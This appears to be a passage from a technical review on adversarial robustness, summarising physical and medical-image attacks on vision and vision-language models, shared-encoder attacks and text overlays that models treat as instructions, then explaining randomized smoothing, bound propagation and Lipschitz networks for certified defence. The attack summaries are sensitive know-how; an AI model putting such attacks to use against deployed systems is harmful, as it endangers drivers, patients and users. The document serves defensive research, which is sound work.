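Several other studies tested attacks in the physical world. *FlyTrap* (2025) used a pattern on an umbrella to draw camera-guided drones closer to the person they were following. *Beyond Crash* (2026) displayed a series of patterns on a phone screen to steer a test vehicle instructed to drive straight ahead. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) used printed patches along the edges of traffic signs, and *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) covered a 1:18 scale model car in camouflage film.

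| Study | System tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Sign recognition in two commercial cars | 97% of runs |
| Wang, Xie and colleagues | Sign recognition in four commercial cars | 2 of 30 combinations |
| *FlyTrap* | Three consumer drones | All three deceived |
| *Beyond Crash* | Research driving model on a test vehicle | Full series of turns in both settings |
| *The Outline of Deception* | Research sign classifier, with full access | Close to 80% |
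| *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* | Three families of research models | 66–73% |

These results are not directly comparable because each study defines success differently. An attack that succeeds against one component may also not affect the whole system. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks made a detector fail more than 70% of the time but did not necessarily change how the car drove. Tracking and planning software can compensate for missed detections. But research models do not always overstate the danger. The *FlyTrap* pattern that transferred best between research models did so only 18.2% of the time, yet it could deceive commercial drones.

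The medical attacks altered image files, not anything in front of a scanner. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) notes that an attacker would have to get access to the images before the model processes them, for example by breaking into the system that processes or transmits them. In *When Background Matters*, Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026) changed only the background of medical images, by up to 16/255, to make vision-language models give a plausible but wrong diagnosis. Another language model rated the answers, and its scores for the attack's success, which are not error rates, were 0.68 to 0.79 on three open models and about 0.46 on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a commercial model.

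All of these results come from experiments. None of the studies traces a recorded incident to a blind spot of the kind that LST finds, and Balasubramanian and colleagues tested only public research models. The studies did not search accident or fraud records, so such incidents may have happened. A confident error that nobody reviews may also never enter those records.

### One encoder in many models

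In most vision-language models, an image encoder turns the picture into a set of numbers, and a language model uses these and the question to produce an answer (described in *Decoder-as-a-Probe*, De Senneville, Bou and colleagues, 2026). If the encoder is $E$ and the language model is $L$, the answer to question $q$ about image $x$ is $L(E(x), q)$. When two images have the same encoding, no language model that relies on it can tell them apart, whatever the question. Any other product that uses the same encoder will confuse them too.

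This applies only when the encodings match. A blind spot can exist without matching encodings, so it may not necessarily carry over to another product. Developers who retrain a public encoder may also make it distinguish images that it used to confuse.

Attackers can save effort by targeting only the image encoder and ignoring the language model. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (Zini, Addad and Kapusta, 2026) tested this on four open models whose encoders contain 1.6% to 18% of the parameters. The attack changed each pixel value by at most 0.05 on a 0 to 1 scale. Every model gave at least 93% of the altered images a description with a different meaning, according to a language model acting as judge. Making a model describe a particular unrelated image instead was much harder, with success rates from 2% to 41%.

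Zini and colleagues note that the 3-billion and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL share an encoder, so an attack on one might work on the other, but they tested only the smaller version. *Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers* (2026) uses the same approach on LLaVA-Med, a medical model, without access to the question or the language model's gradients.

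Attacks that transfer between models are better evidence that a weakness can spread. Wang, Yang and colleagues designed their noise pattern on one pathology model, UNI2-h. Without any adjustment, it reduced the accuracy of Virchow2 from 97.23% to 25.52% and that of Prov-GigaPath from 96.42% to 48.69%. Ghosh and colleagues designed their attack on four public CLIP encoders. It partly succeeded on Gemini, which suggests that the models share weaknesses, but not that Gemini contains a CLIP encoder. Both attacks use small changes, so neither shows that large blind spots spread in the same way.

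Errors can also arise outside a shared encoder. Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, made mild changes to images, such as shifting or rotating them or adding text. A small Qwen3-VL model gave a different answer after at least one change for 37.6% of the images, and larger models were no more stable. Overlaid text that suggested an answer changed the model's choice 19.2% of the time, compared with 6.4% for random text and 4.3% for an empty box. They attribute most of this difference to the language model treating the text as an instruction, which a better image encoder would not necessarily prevent.

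## How does randomized smoothing certify a prediction?

Early methods for certifying a prediction analysed a network layer by layer and did not scale to ImageNet classifiers. Randomized smoothing needs only the classifier's answers. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. Lécuyer and others first used it as a provable defence, under the name PixelDP. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) then derived the largest radius around the image within which these answers can guarantee that the prediction stays the same.

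### A vote among noisy copies

Smoothing starts from an existing classifier $f$, the base classifier, and builds a new one, $g$:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; P\big(f(x+\eta) = c\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

The classifier $g$ returns the class that $f$ is most likely to choose after Gaussian noise $\eta$ is added to the image. The noise changes each pixel value independently, with standard deviation $\sigma$. If $\sigma$ is 0.5 on a 0 to 1 scale, about a third of the values change by more than half the full range.

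This noise is much larger than the changes it protects against. At $\sigma = 0.5$, a noisy copy of an ImageNet image is at an L2 distance of about 194 from the original, which is farther than a different photograph would typically be. But because the noise points in a random direction, it moves the image by only about 0.5 along any one direction chosen in advance. An attacker's change has a single direction, and the proof depends on the noise along that direction.

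### Why a small change cannot overturn the vote

Suppose $f$ assigns a share $p_A$ of the noisy copies to class A and a share $p_B$ to the runner-up, class B. An attacker who changes the image by $\delta$ shifts the cloud of noisy copies by $\delta$. If $\delta$ is small, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the shares cannot change much.

To find the limit, Cohen and colleagues considered every classifier that would produce these shares at $x$ and looked for the one whose vote for A falls most after the shift. The shift makes some noisy copies more likely and others less likely. For a copy $y$, the new likelihood divided by the old one is

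$$\exp\left(\frac{\delta \cdot (y-x)}{\sigma^2} - \frac{\|\delta\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

This ratio depends only on how far $y$ lies from $x$ in the direction of $\delta$. The worst classifier therefore assigns class A to the share $p_A of copies that lie furthest in the direction of $-\delta$. Its boundary is a hyperplane perpendicular to $\delta$, and class A fills the half-space on the $-\delta$ side.

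The problem now has only one dimension. Let $\Phi(t)$ be the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$, and let $\Phi^{-1}$ be the inverse function, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.5) = 0$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.99) \approx 2.33$. The wall stands at a distance of $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ from $x$. The attacker moves the cloud's centre towards it by $\|\delta\|$, which reduces the share of A to

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right)$$

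For example, with $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p_A = 0.99$, a change of size 0.5 can lower the share to no less than 90.8%, and a change of size 1 to no less than 62.8%.

The same argument gives the largest possible share for B after the shift, $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_B) + \|\delta\|/\sigma)$. Class A stays ahead as long as its smallest possible share is above B's largest, which is true for every change smaller than

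$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Nobody can prove a larger radius from $p_A$ and $p_B$ alone, because the base classifier might be the half-space classifier. Real networks have more complicated boundaries, so the true radius is often larger. The guarantee applies only to $g$, so a tiny change to the image may still change the base classifier's prediction.

### From a sample of votes to a certificate

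For a neural network, nobody can calculate the vote shares exactly. Cohen and colleagues estimate them as follows:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and choose the most common class as the candidate.
2. Classify 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count the votes for the candidate.
3. Calculate a lower bound on $p_A$ that is correct with a probability of at least 99.9%.
4. If the bound is above 0.5, return the candidate and the radius $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$, using the bound in place of $p_A$. Otherwise, abstain.

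Step 2 uses fresh copies because a class that won the first vote partly by luck would look too strong if the same votes counted again. Step 4 simplifies the formula by assuming that all the remaining votes go to a single rival, so $p_B = 1 - p_A$. The resulting radius is still valid but can be much smaller than necessary. If A has 60% of the votes and its strongest rival only 10%, the full formula gives a radius of 0.38 at $\sigma = 0.5$, and the simpler one gives 0.13.

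Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.5 and the classifier labels 99,100 of the 100,000 copies "goose". The lower bound is then about 0.99, and the certified radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. A change of this size could move 1,000 of the image's values by about nine each on the 0 to 255 scale.

Even a unanimous vote does not give an unlimited radius, because a finite sample cannot prove that $p_A$ is exactly 1. If all $n$ copies receive the same label and the permitted error rate is $\alpha$, the lower bound is $\alpha^{1/n}$. At $\sigma = 0.5$ and an error rate of 0.1%, the largest possible radius grows slowly with the number of samples:

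| Noisy copies | Largest radius |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.17 |

Certifying a radius of 2.5 would take about 24 million noisy copies of the image. For a fixed number of copies, the largest certifiable radius grows in proportion to the noise level $\sigma$, but stronger noise also makes the copies harder to classify.

Predicting without a certificate takes much less computation. With 100 copies, it took Cohen and colleagues 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image, though the program abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker can make the program abstain by bringing the vote close to a tie. A change within the certified radius may do this, although it cannot make another class the true winner.

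### The cost of a certificate

Certifying one ImageNet image took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds on one graphics processor. At that rate, the 50,000 images that researchers commonly use for testing would take over 1,500 hours, as *RRISE* (2026) also calculates. Certification takes longer with larger base classifiers.

*LipNeXt* (2026), which presents a network with built-in limits on how fast its output can change, raises a second objection, that even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate is too high for security-critical uses and that lowering it would take many more samples. The sampling formula suggests that the error rate is a smaller obstacle than the number of samples, because it can be lowered with little loss of radius. Lowering it from one in a thousand to one in a million, with the same 100,000 samples, reduces the largest radius at $\sigma = 0.5$ from 1.91 to 1.82. In the goose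 example, the radius falls from 1.16 to about 1.15.

Several methods from 2026 reduce the number of samples but weaken or complicate the guarantee. *RRISE* trains a second network to predict the vote shares directly, then uses calibration images to convert its predictions into radii that hold with high probability.

In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) replace the certificate with a test that takes less computation. They adjust the test on calibration images so that, on average, it approves at most a chosen share of future images whose prediction an attacker has changed. In one ImageNet experiment with a radius of 0.14 and a limit of 5%, the test needed one noisy copy of each image, whereas ordinary smoothing needed 1,950. Both methods used another 50 copies to choose the label, so the test reduced total computation by a factor of 39.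 It approved 56% of images, compared with 70% for ordinary smoothing. Running the full procedure on every image the test rejected raised the share to 72%, but total computation was then only 2.4 times lower than for ordinary smoothing.

The 5% limit applies to the average over future images, not to each one, so the errors could all fall in one class or group of images. An attacker who can choose which image to alter could look for such a group, and the average would give no protection.

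In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) run the network once and approximate how noise would affect its class scores. They then sample from this approximation, which takes far less computation than classifying noisy images. They report nearly tenfold reductions in computation on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and speedups of up to 494 times on small devices such as a Raspberry Pi 4.

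The guarantee that Lin and colleagues describe as formal depends on how well their approximation matches the real network. The method treats most of the network as linear around the image, which is reasonable for small changes. Noise with $\sigma = 0.25$ has an L2 norm of about 97 on an ImageNet image, so the linear assumption is doubtful at that scale. The confidence bound accounts for the limited number of samples, but not for error in the approximation.

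### How certified accuracy has improved

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but one trained only on clean images tends to classify noisy ones inconsistently, so few of its predictions can be certified. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained on images with the same level of noise that smoothing adds. Their ResNet-50 reached a certified accuracy of 49% on ImageNet at an L2 radius of 0.5, compared with 16% for PixelDP. At a radius of 3, the ResNet-50's certified accuracy was 12%.

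Hadi Salman and others combined smoothing with adversarial training in SmoothAdv (2019). The method searches for changes that mislead the smoothed classifier, not just the base classifier, and then trains the base classifier on the altered images. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) reports that SmoothAdv reached a certified accuracy of 56% at a radius of 0.5 and 20% at a radius of 3.

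Both methods require a specially trained classifier. In 2020, Salman and others avoided this by putting a denoiser, a network that removes noise from images, in front of an ordinary classifier. The theorem still applies because the denoiser and classifier together count as the base classifier. Their denoisers were not very good, and certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 was only 33%.

Carlini and colleagues used a diffusion model instead. These models generate images by removing Gaussian noise, and they learn to do so from training images with different amounts of noise. At step $t$, the model expects a picture of the form

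$$x_t = \sqrt{a_t}\, x + \sqrt{1-a_t}\, u$$

where $u$ is noise with standard deviation 1 and $a_t$ falls as $t$ increases. To use the model for smoothing, a program finds the step at which $(1-a_t)/a_t = \sigma^2$, multiplies the noisy image by $\sqrt{a_t}$ and passes it to the model. For example, noise of 0.5 on the usual 0 to 1 scale becomes noise of 1 on the model's scale, which runs from −1 to 1. The right step is then the one where $a_t$ is 0.5 and the image and the noise have equal weight.

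A diffusion model normally removes noise over hundreds of steps. Carlini and colleagues used a single step, which took less computation and gave the classifier more accurate images. They suggest that the first step uses all the available information about the original image, and that later steps can only destroy some of it by adding new noise.

Their certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 was 71.1%, with neither network retrained. The denoiser may not account for all of that accuracy, since the classifier had 305 million parameters, had trained on extra data and was 88.6% accurate on unaltered photographs. The advantage disappeared at larger radii. The paper's table lists an older method, DRT, with 39.8% at 1.5 and 30.4% at 2, compared with 38.1% and 29.5% for the diffusion method, although the paper claims the best results up to a radius of 2. At a radius of 3, DRT reached 23.4% and the diffusion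 method 13.1%.

Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, explain why strong noise causes problems. If the model estimates the noise as $\hat{u}$ when it is really $u$, the denoised image is

$$\hat{x} = x + \sigma(u - \hat{u})$$

Any error in the estimate is multiplied by $\sigma$, so the classifier receives less familiar images as the noise grows. Hedayatnia and colleagues adjust a random noise sample in the direction that raises the classifier's loss, to find noise that the denoiser handles badly. They then train the classifier on the denoised result.

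Their figures are the highest of the recent ImageNet results below, but they tested only 100 images, so each figure has a standard error of up to five percentage points. On the same benchmark, they measured 74% at a radius of 0.5 and 29% at a radius of 3 for their own method, compared with 68% and 22% for a diffusion method whose classifier had trained on randomly noised and denoised images. Their method scored higher at every radius they list, but a larger test is needed to establish by how much.

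Two other recent methods scored lower. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) chooses a noise level for each image. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (Dhar, Xia and colleagues, 2026) adds randomness inside a network with limits on how fast its output can change. The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet in per cent.

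| Method | Radius 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 49 | 37 | 29 | 19 | 12 |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | 71.1 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 29.5 | 13.1 |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | 74 | 64 | 56 | 40 | 29 |
| Sun and colleagues, 2025 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 | – |
| Dhar and colleagues, 2026 | 55.6 | 41.1 | 32.7 | 24.8 | – |

Except in the row for Sun and colleagues, each figure uses the noise level that worked best at that radius, so a row may combine several classifiers, whereas a user would have to choose one. The comparison also omits methods such as *DiffSmooth* (2023), which adds a second round of smoothing after the diffusion model and claims better results than eight earlier methods.

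Dhar and colleagues report a large improvement over ordinary smoothing, but their baseline is unusually weak. They report that ordinary smoothing has zero certified accuracy at a radius of 1 with $\sigma = 0.5$, where Cohen and colleagues measured 37%.

### What heavy noise does to narrow classes

Sun and colleagues tested the diffusion method at two noise levels. With $\sigma = 0.5$, its certified accuracy was 64.4% at a radius of 0.5 but zero at a radius of 2. With $\sigma = 1$, it was 47.8% and 24.0% at the same radii. The zero occurred because they used 10,000 copies per image, which limits any certificate at $\sigma = 0.5$ to a radius of 1.60. Accuracy at the smaller radius was lower with $\sigma = 1$ because of the stronger noise.

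Their own method uses a second smoothed network to choose the noise level. The proof requires this choice to stay the same throughout the certified ball, so they also certify the choice and report the smaller of the two radii. On ImageNet, the method's certified accuracy is lower than that of the better fixed noise level at every radius they tested. But one system can certify both small and large radii, though it needs about 60% more computation on CIFAR-10.

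Heavy noise can also change which class wins, even when the base classifier is right about the original image. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) shows that smoothing shrinks cone-shaped decision regions if they are narrow enough. Most noisy copies of an image near the tip of such a cone land outside it, so the surrounding class wins the vote.

A right-angled corner in two dimensions shows the effect. Suppose class A occupies all points where both coordinates are positive. A point $(b, b)$ keeps the label A only if more than half of its noisy copies stay in the corner, which requires $\Phi(b/\sigma)^2 > 0.5$. The tip therefore moves inward by about $0.77\sigma$. This distance is proportional to $\sigma$ because a corner looks the same at every scale. With 100 coordinates that must all be positive, the tip moves by about $25\sigma$. If class A instead occupies a strip less than about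 $1.35\sigma$ wide, the region vanishes altogether, because no point in the strip has more than half of its noisy copies inside it.

This is useful when the narrow region is an error, such as a small pocket of "cleaver" inside the region for "goose". But if the region belongs to a real class that differs from its neighbours only in fine details, smoothing gives its images the neighbours' label and makes the classifier less sensitive to a real difference. Training with noise may widen such regions, so the geometry alone does not show how many images a trained system mislabels in this way. In Cohen and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on unaltered ImageNet images fell from 67% at $\sigma = 0.25$ to 44% at $\sigma = 1$. Shrinking regions and the loss of visible detail may each explain part of this drop.

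### Weak guarantees for changes to every pixel

Smoothing with Gaussian noise gives an L2 guarantee, which is weak against attacks that change every pixel slightly. Changing all $d$ values of an image by the same amount $e$ moves it an L2 distance of $e\sqrt{d}$, so a certificate with L2 radius $R$ guarantees an L-infinity radius of only $R/\sqrt{d}$. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (Hong, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) lists this radius in its comparison of noise types.

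For an ImageNet image, $\sqrt{d}$ is about 388, so the radius of 1.16 in the goose example shrinks to 0.003, or about three-quarters of one step on the 0 to 255 scale. Covering the common limit of 4/255 would require an L2 radius of 6.1. With 100,000 samples, smoothing can certify that radius only if $\sigma$ is at least 1.6 and every noisy copy receives the same label.

The problem is less extreme but still severe on CIFAR-10. The usual limit of 8/255 corresponds to an L2 radius of about 1.74, and the classifier by Sun and colleagues had a certified accuracy of 8.8% at 1.75. The best network tested by Bartoldson and colleagues kept about 74% accuracy under attack at 8/255. Because these are different networks, the gap between them is not an exact measure of how much robustness the certificates miss.

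Higher resolution does not increase the certified L-infinity radius. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images tolerate stronger noise, because neighbouring pixels show nearly the same thing and their noise averages out. If the width and height both double, $\sigma$ can roughly double too, and so can the L2 radius. But dividing by $\sqrt{d}$, which also doubles, leaves the L-infinity radius about the same.

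Other types of noise can produce formulas without $\sqrt{d}$, but the dimension can still limit the radius by restricting how strong the noise can be. One distribution in the comparison by Hong and colleagues has an L-infinity radius of $\lambda \log\frac{1}{2(1-p_A)}$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the noise. The largest change the noise makes to any value is typically about $d\lambda$. Keeping that change near 0.5 on an ImageNet image would require a $\lambda$ of about 0.000003, which would make the certified radius negligible.

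Hong and colleagues add different amounts of noise to different pixels, which stretches the guaranteed region from a ball into an ellipsoid. The guarantee then covers larger changes to pixels with more noise. An attacker can still change the pixels with the least noise, so the radius that holds in every direction depends on the smallest noise level in the image.

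## How do deterministic certificates work?

Randomized smoothing uses only a classifier's outputs on random samples, so each of its certificates has a small chance of being wrong. Deterministic methods instead use the network's weights to prove a limit on how much its output can change. Bound propagation tracks a range of inputs through the network. It suits small changes to every pixel, for which smoothing gives weak guarantees. Lipschitz networks have a built-in limit on how fast their scores can change, so one ordinary pass is enough to certify an image.

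### Pushing an interval through a small network

Suppose a network has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and an attacker can set each to any value from −1 to 1. It has two ReLU neurons, and its output $m$ is the lead of the correct class over its only rival:

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad m = 2.5 - h_1 - h_2$$

The prediction is safe if $m$ is always above zero. Interval bound propagation (IBP) calculates the lowest and highest possible value of each number in turn:

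1. Both $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$ lie between −2 and 2.
2. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so $h_1$ and $h_2$ lie between 0 and 2.
3. The lead $m$ is therefore at least 2.5 − 2 − 2 = −1.5.

This bound is negative, so IBP cannot certify the prediction, although the true minimum is 0.5. The neuron $h_1$ reaches 2 only when $x_2$ is 1, and $h_2$ reaches 2 only when $x_2$ is −1. IBP bounds each neuron separately, so step 3 combines two cases that cannot occur together.

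Such errors build up from layer to layer. For example, a layer might replace two numbers with their sum and their difference, each divided by √2. Applying it twice returns the original numbers, but IBP's intervals double in width. If both numbers start between −1 and 1, their true range after 20 such layers is still −1 to 1, while IBP gives −1,024 to 1,024. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024), a benchmark of training methods, also describes IBP's error as growing exponentially with depth.

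### Linear bounds and branching

CROWN, a tighter method, bounds each neuron with straight lines instead of constants. When the input $a$ of a ReLU lies between −2 and 2, its output is never above the line $0.5a + 1$. Using this line for both neurons gives

$$h_1 + h_2 \le 0.5(x_1 + x_2) + 1 + 0.5(x_1 - x_2) + 1 = x_1 + 2$$

The two $x_2$ terms cancel, which does not happen with intervals. The lead is now at least $0.5 - x_1$, which can be as low as −0.5. That is better than −1.5 but still not enough for a certificate.

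If a neuron increases the lead instead of reducing it, CROWN needs a line below the ReLU. Any line through zero with a slope between 0 and 1 is valid, and the best slope depends on the rest of the network. An extension called α-CROWN adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent to make the final bound as high as possible.

Branch and bound can remove the remaining error by splitting the problem into cases. A ReLU bends only at zero, so it is exactly linear once the sign of its input is fixed. The example needs three cases:

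- If $x_1 + x_2$ is negative, $h_1$ is 0 and $h_2$ is at most 2, so the lead is at least 0.5.
- If $x_1 + x_2$ is positive or zero and $x_1 - x_2$ is negative, $h_2$ is 0 and $h_1$ is at most 2, so the lead is again at least 0.5.
- If neither is negative, $h_1 + h_2$ is exactly $2x_1$, which is at most 2, and the lead is at least 0.5.

The cases cover every possible input, so the prediction is certified. But if the signs of *k* neurons can vary, there can be up to $2^k$ cases, which is more than a billion for 30 neurons. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a review of ten years of research, cites a proof that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. No known method avoids this rapid growth in the worst case, though a good program can often settle large groups of cases with one bound.

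The program α,β-CROWN combines optimised linear bounds with branch and bound and handles many cases at once on a graphics processor. It ranked first of 13 programs in a 2026 competition that gave 10 points for a correct answer and deducted 150 for a wrong one (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

Its test networks were far smaller than the current image classifiers that verification would need to handle. The two vision transformers had 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, and the task was to verify them on CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity limit of 1/255. DeiT-S, the small transformer from the blind-spot measurements, has roughly 300 times as many parameters.

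### Training a network that is easy to verify

A network can resist every known attack and still be practically impossible to verify. Mao and colleagues trained a seven-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with ordinary adversarial training. It kept 72.4% accuracy under attack at a perturbation limit of 2/255, but their verification program could not certify any of the first ten test images within 1,000 seconds each.

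Certified training avoids this by making the bounds part of the training loss. With IBP, the loss takes the following form, as Xu and Singh (2024), in *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations*, write it:

$$L_{\text{IBP}} = \ln\Big(1 + \sum_{i \neq y} e^{\overline{o}_i - \underline{o}_y}\Big)$$

Here $\underline{o}_y$ is the lowest possible score of the correct class and $\overline{o}_i$ is the highest possible score of another class $i$. This is the usual classification loss, calculated with every score at its worst value at the same time. It is an upper bound on the true worst-case loss, while PGD gives a lower bound.

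IBP works better in training than its loose bounds would suggest because training favours weights for which the intervals are close to the true ranges. This restricts the network strongly and tends to switch off many neurons. At 2/255, the IBP network classified only 67.5% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 88.7% for the adversarially trained one.

Researchers have often found that training with tighter bounds gives worse results, even though one would expect tighter bounds to restrict the network less. Mao and colleagues cite earlier studies that attribute this to the shape of the loss, which can change abruptly or become very sensitive to the weights when the bounds are tighter. For example, a common rule for choosing CROWN's lower line sets the slope to 1 if the positive part of a neuron's interval is longer than the negative part, and to 0 otherwise. For an interval from −1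 to 1.01, the lower line reaches −1 at its left end. If the interval shifts to −1.01 to 1, the line becomes flat at 0. The gradients used in training don't reflect this jump, whereas interval bounds change continuously with the weights.

Poor tuning may explain part of the paradox. When Mao and colleagues tuned every method carefully, CROWN-IBP, which uses linear bounds for the final layer, certified more images than IBP in three of five settings. It still did worse on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where it certified 32.6% of images to IBP's 35.3%.

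The best recent methods use training losses that are not valid bounds. SABR finds an adversarial example and applies IBP only to a small box around it. MTL-IBP uses a weighted average of the PGD and IBP losses. The final guarantee still holds because a verification program checks the finished network separately.

The table gives CIFAR-10 results in per cent. The last row comes from Ladner and colleagues, who used α,β-CROWN with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The other rows come from Mao and colleagues.

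| Training method | Clean, 2/255 | Certified | Under attack | Clean, 8/255 | Certified | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (PGD) | 88.7 | about 0 | 72.4 | 78.7 | about 0 | 35.9 |
| IBP | 67.5 | 56.0 | 56.1 | 48.5 | 35.3 | 35.5 |
| SABR | 77.9 | 63.6 | 65.6 | 52.7 | 35.3 | 36.1 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.8 | 64.4 | 67.7 | 54.3 | 35.4 | 36.0 |
| Competition network, 2026 | 83.5 | 66.0 | – | 57.2 | 35.5 | – |

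At 2/255, verification time has become a limit. Ladner and colleagues also list a wider network with a certified accuracy of only 60.3%, but the program timed out on 14.3% of its images, compared with 6.6% for the standard network. If all the unfinished images were robust, the wider network would reach 74.6% and the standard one 72.6%, so the wider network might be the more robust of the two. At 8/255, the program timed out on only 1.3% of the standard network's images, so a faster program could add very little to its certified accuracy.

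### From a margin to a radius

Lipschitz networks avoid this search. Suppose the scores $F(x)$ have a Lipschitz constant $L$ in L2 distance, which means that a change $\delta$ to the image moves the vector of scores by at most $L\|\delta\|$. The margin $M$ is the difference between the highest score and the second highest. An attacker has to eliminate the lead over some rival by lowering one score and raising another. The most efficient way is to move both by the same amount, so a score change of length $s$ can reduce the lead by at most $\sqrt{2}\,s$. The prediction therefore cannot change within the radius

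$$R = \frac{M}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

For example, if "goose" leads by 1.4 and $L$ is 1, the certified radius is about 0.99. If $L$ is 100, the same lead gives a radius of 0.0099. A large margin alone is therefore weak evidence of robustness. Brau and colleagues show that an ordinary ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2 on one CIFAR-10 image, but the margin falls to zero at a distance of about 0.07. A Lipschitz network has a certified radius of 0.24 for the same image.

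The easiest way to bound $L$ for a whole network is to multiply the constants of its layers. For a linear layer, the constant is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. The product is a valid upper bound but can be far too large. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two numbers and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they change nothing, so the true constant is 1, but the product is 2 × 2 = 4. After ten such pairs, the product is about a million, and the certified radius is about a million times smaller than the true constant would give.

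Dividing each layer by its own Lipschitz constant does not help. The first layer would then keep the first number and divide the second by four, and the next layer would do the reverse. The product of the constants would be 1, but each pair of layers would divide both numbers by four. After ten pairs, the margin and the certified radius would both be about a million times smaller.

Orthogonal layers solve both problems. A matrix $W$ is orthogonal if $W^\top W = I$, which gives

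$$\|Wv\|^2 = v^\top W^\top W v = \|v\|^2$$

An orthogonal layer can rotate or reflect a vector but never changes its length. Its L2 Lipschitz constant is therefore exactly 1, with no stretching or shrinking in any direction, so the product of the constants for a chain of orthogonal layers is the chain's exact constant. The sum-and-difference layer that doubled the intervals is orthogonal, so the same operation can make an interval bound much looser while leaving an L2 bound tight. This helps explain why the two approaches specialise in different norms.

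The non-linear steps between layers can still lose information. ReLU, for example, erases any difference between two negative numbers. Many Lipschitz networks therefore sort small groups of numbers, which rearranges the values without discarding any.

### Ten years of orthogonal layers

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues multiplied the Lipschitz constants of network layers and found the products very large. According to Brau and colleagues, researchers have since tried three ways to control these products. Parseval networks, which Cisse and others introduced in 2017, add a penalty on $\|W^\top W - I\|^2$ to the loss. This pulls the weights towards orthogonality, but in practice they never quite reach it, so the penalty does not strictly limit the network's Lipschitz constant.

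Most later methods train an unrestricted matrix $\theta$ and convert it into an orthogonal one. For example, the matrix exponential of $\theta - \theta^\top$ is always orthogonal. This conversion adds computation to every training step and is harder for convolutions. Several methods, including the one by Lai and colleagues, handle convolutions by transforming the image and the weights into frequencies and back.

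Brau and colleagues describe a third approach, in which the training algorithm itself keeps the matrices orthogonal at every step. LipNeXt, a network presented in January 2026, uses this approach.

All three still need a loss that rewards large margins, because a network with a small Lipschitz constant and tiny margins certifies almost nothing. A common method subtracts $\sqrt{2}L\varepsilon$ from the correct class's score during training. To reach a low loss, the network must then score the correct class far enough above the others to certify the radius $\varepsilon$.

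### How LipNeXt works

An ordinary training step adds a small matrix to the weights, which usually makes an orthogonal matrix $X$ slightly non-orthogonal. LipNeXt multiplies instead:

$$X_{\text{new}} = X e^{A}$$

Here $A$ is a small matrix derived from the gradient, with $A^\top = -A$. This property makes $e^A$ orthogonal, and the product of two orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal. Calculating $e^A$ exactly takes a lot of computation, so for small steps the program uses $I + A + \frac{1}{2}A^2$. For a two-dimensional rotation by 0.01 radians, this approximation lengthens vectors by about one part in 800 million. The errors still accumulate, so after each pass through the training data the program replaces every weight matrix with the nearest orthogonal one.

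LipNeXt also replaces convolutions, which combine each pixel with its neighbours. Averaging neighbouring pixels, for instance, completely erases a pattern that alternates between +1 and −1. *LipNeXt* includes a proof that a convolution on a single channel (one layer of numbers across the image) preserves all distances only if it has exactly one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. The proof assumes that the image wraps around at its edges. Such a convolution only shifts the channel and perhaps reverses its sign, so LipNeXt uses shifts directly. Each block of the network calculates

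$$Z = \sigma\big(M R^\top S(R(X + p)) + b\big)$$

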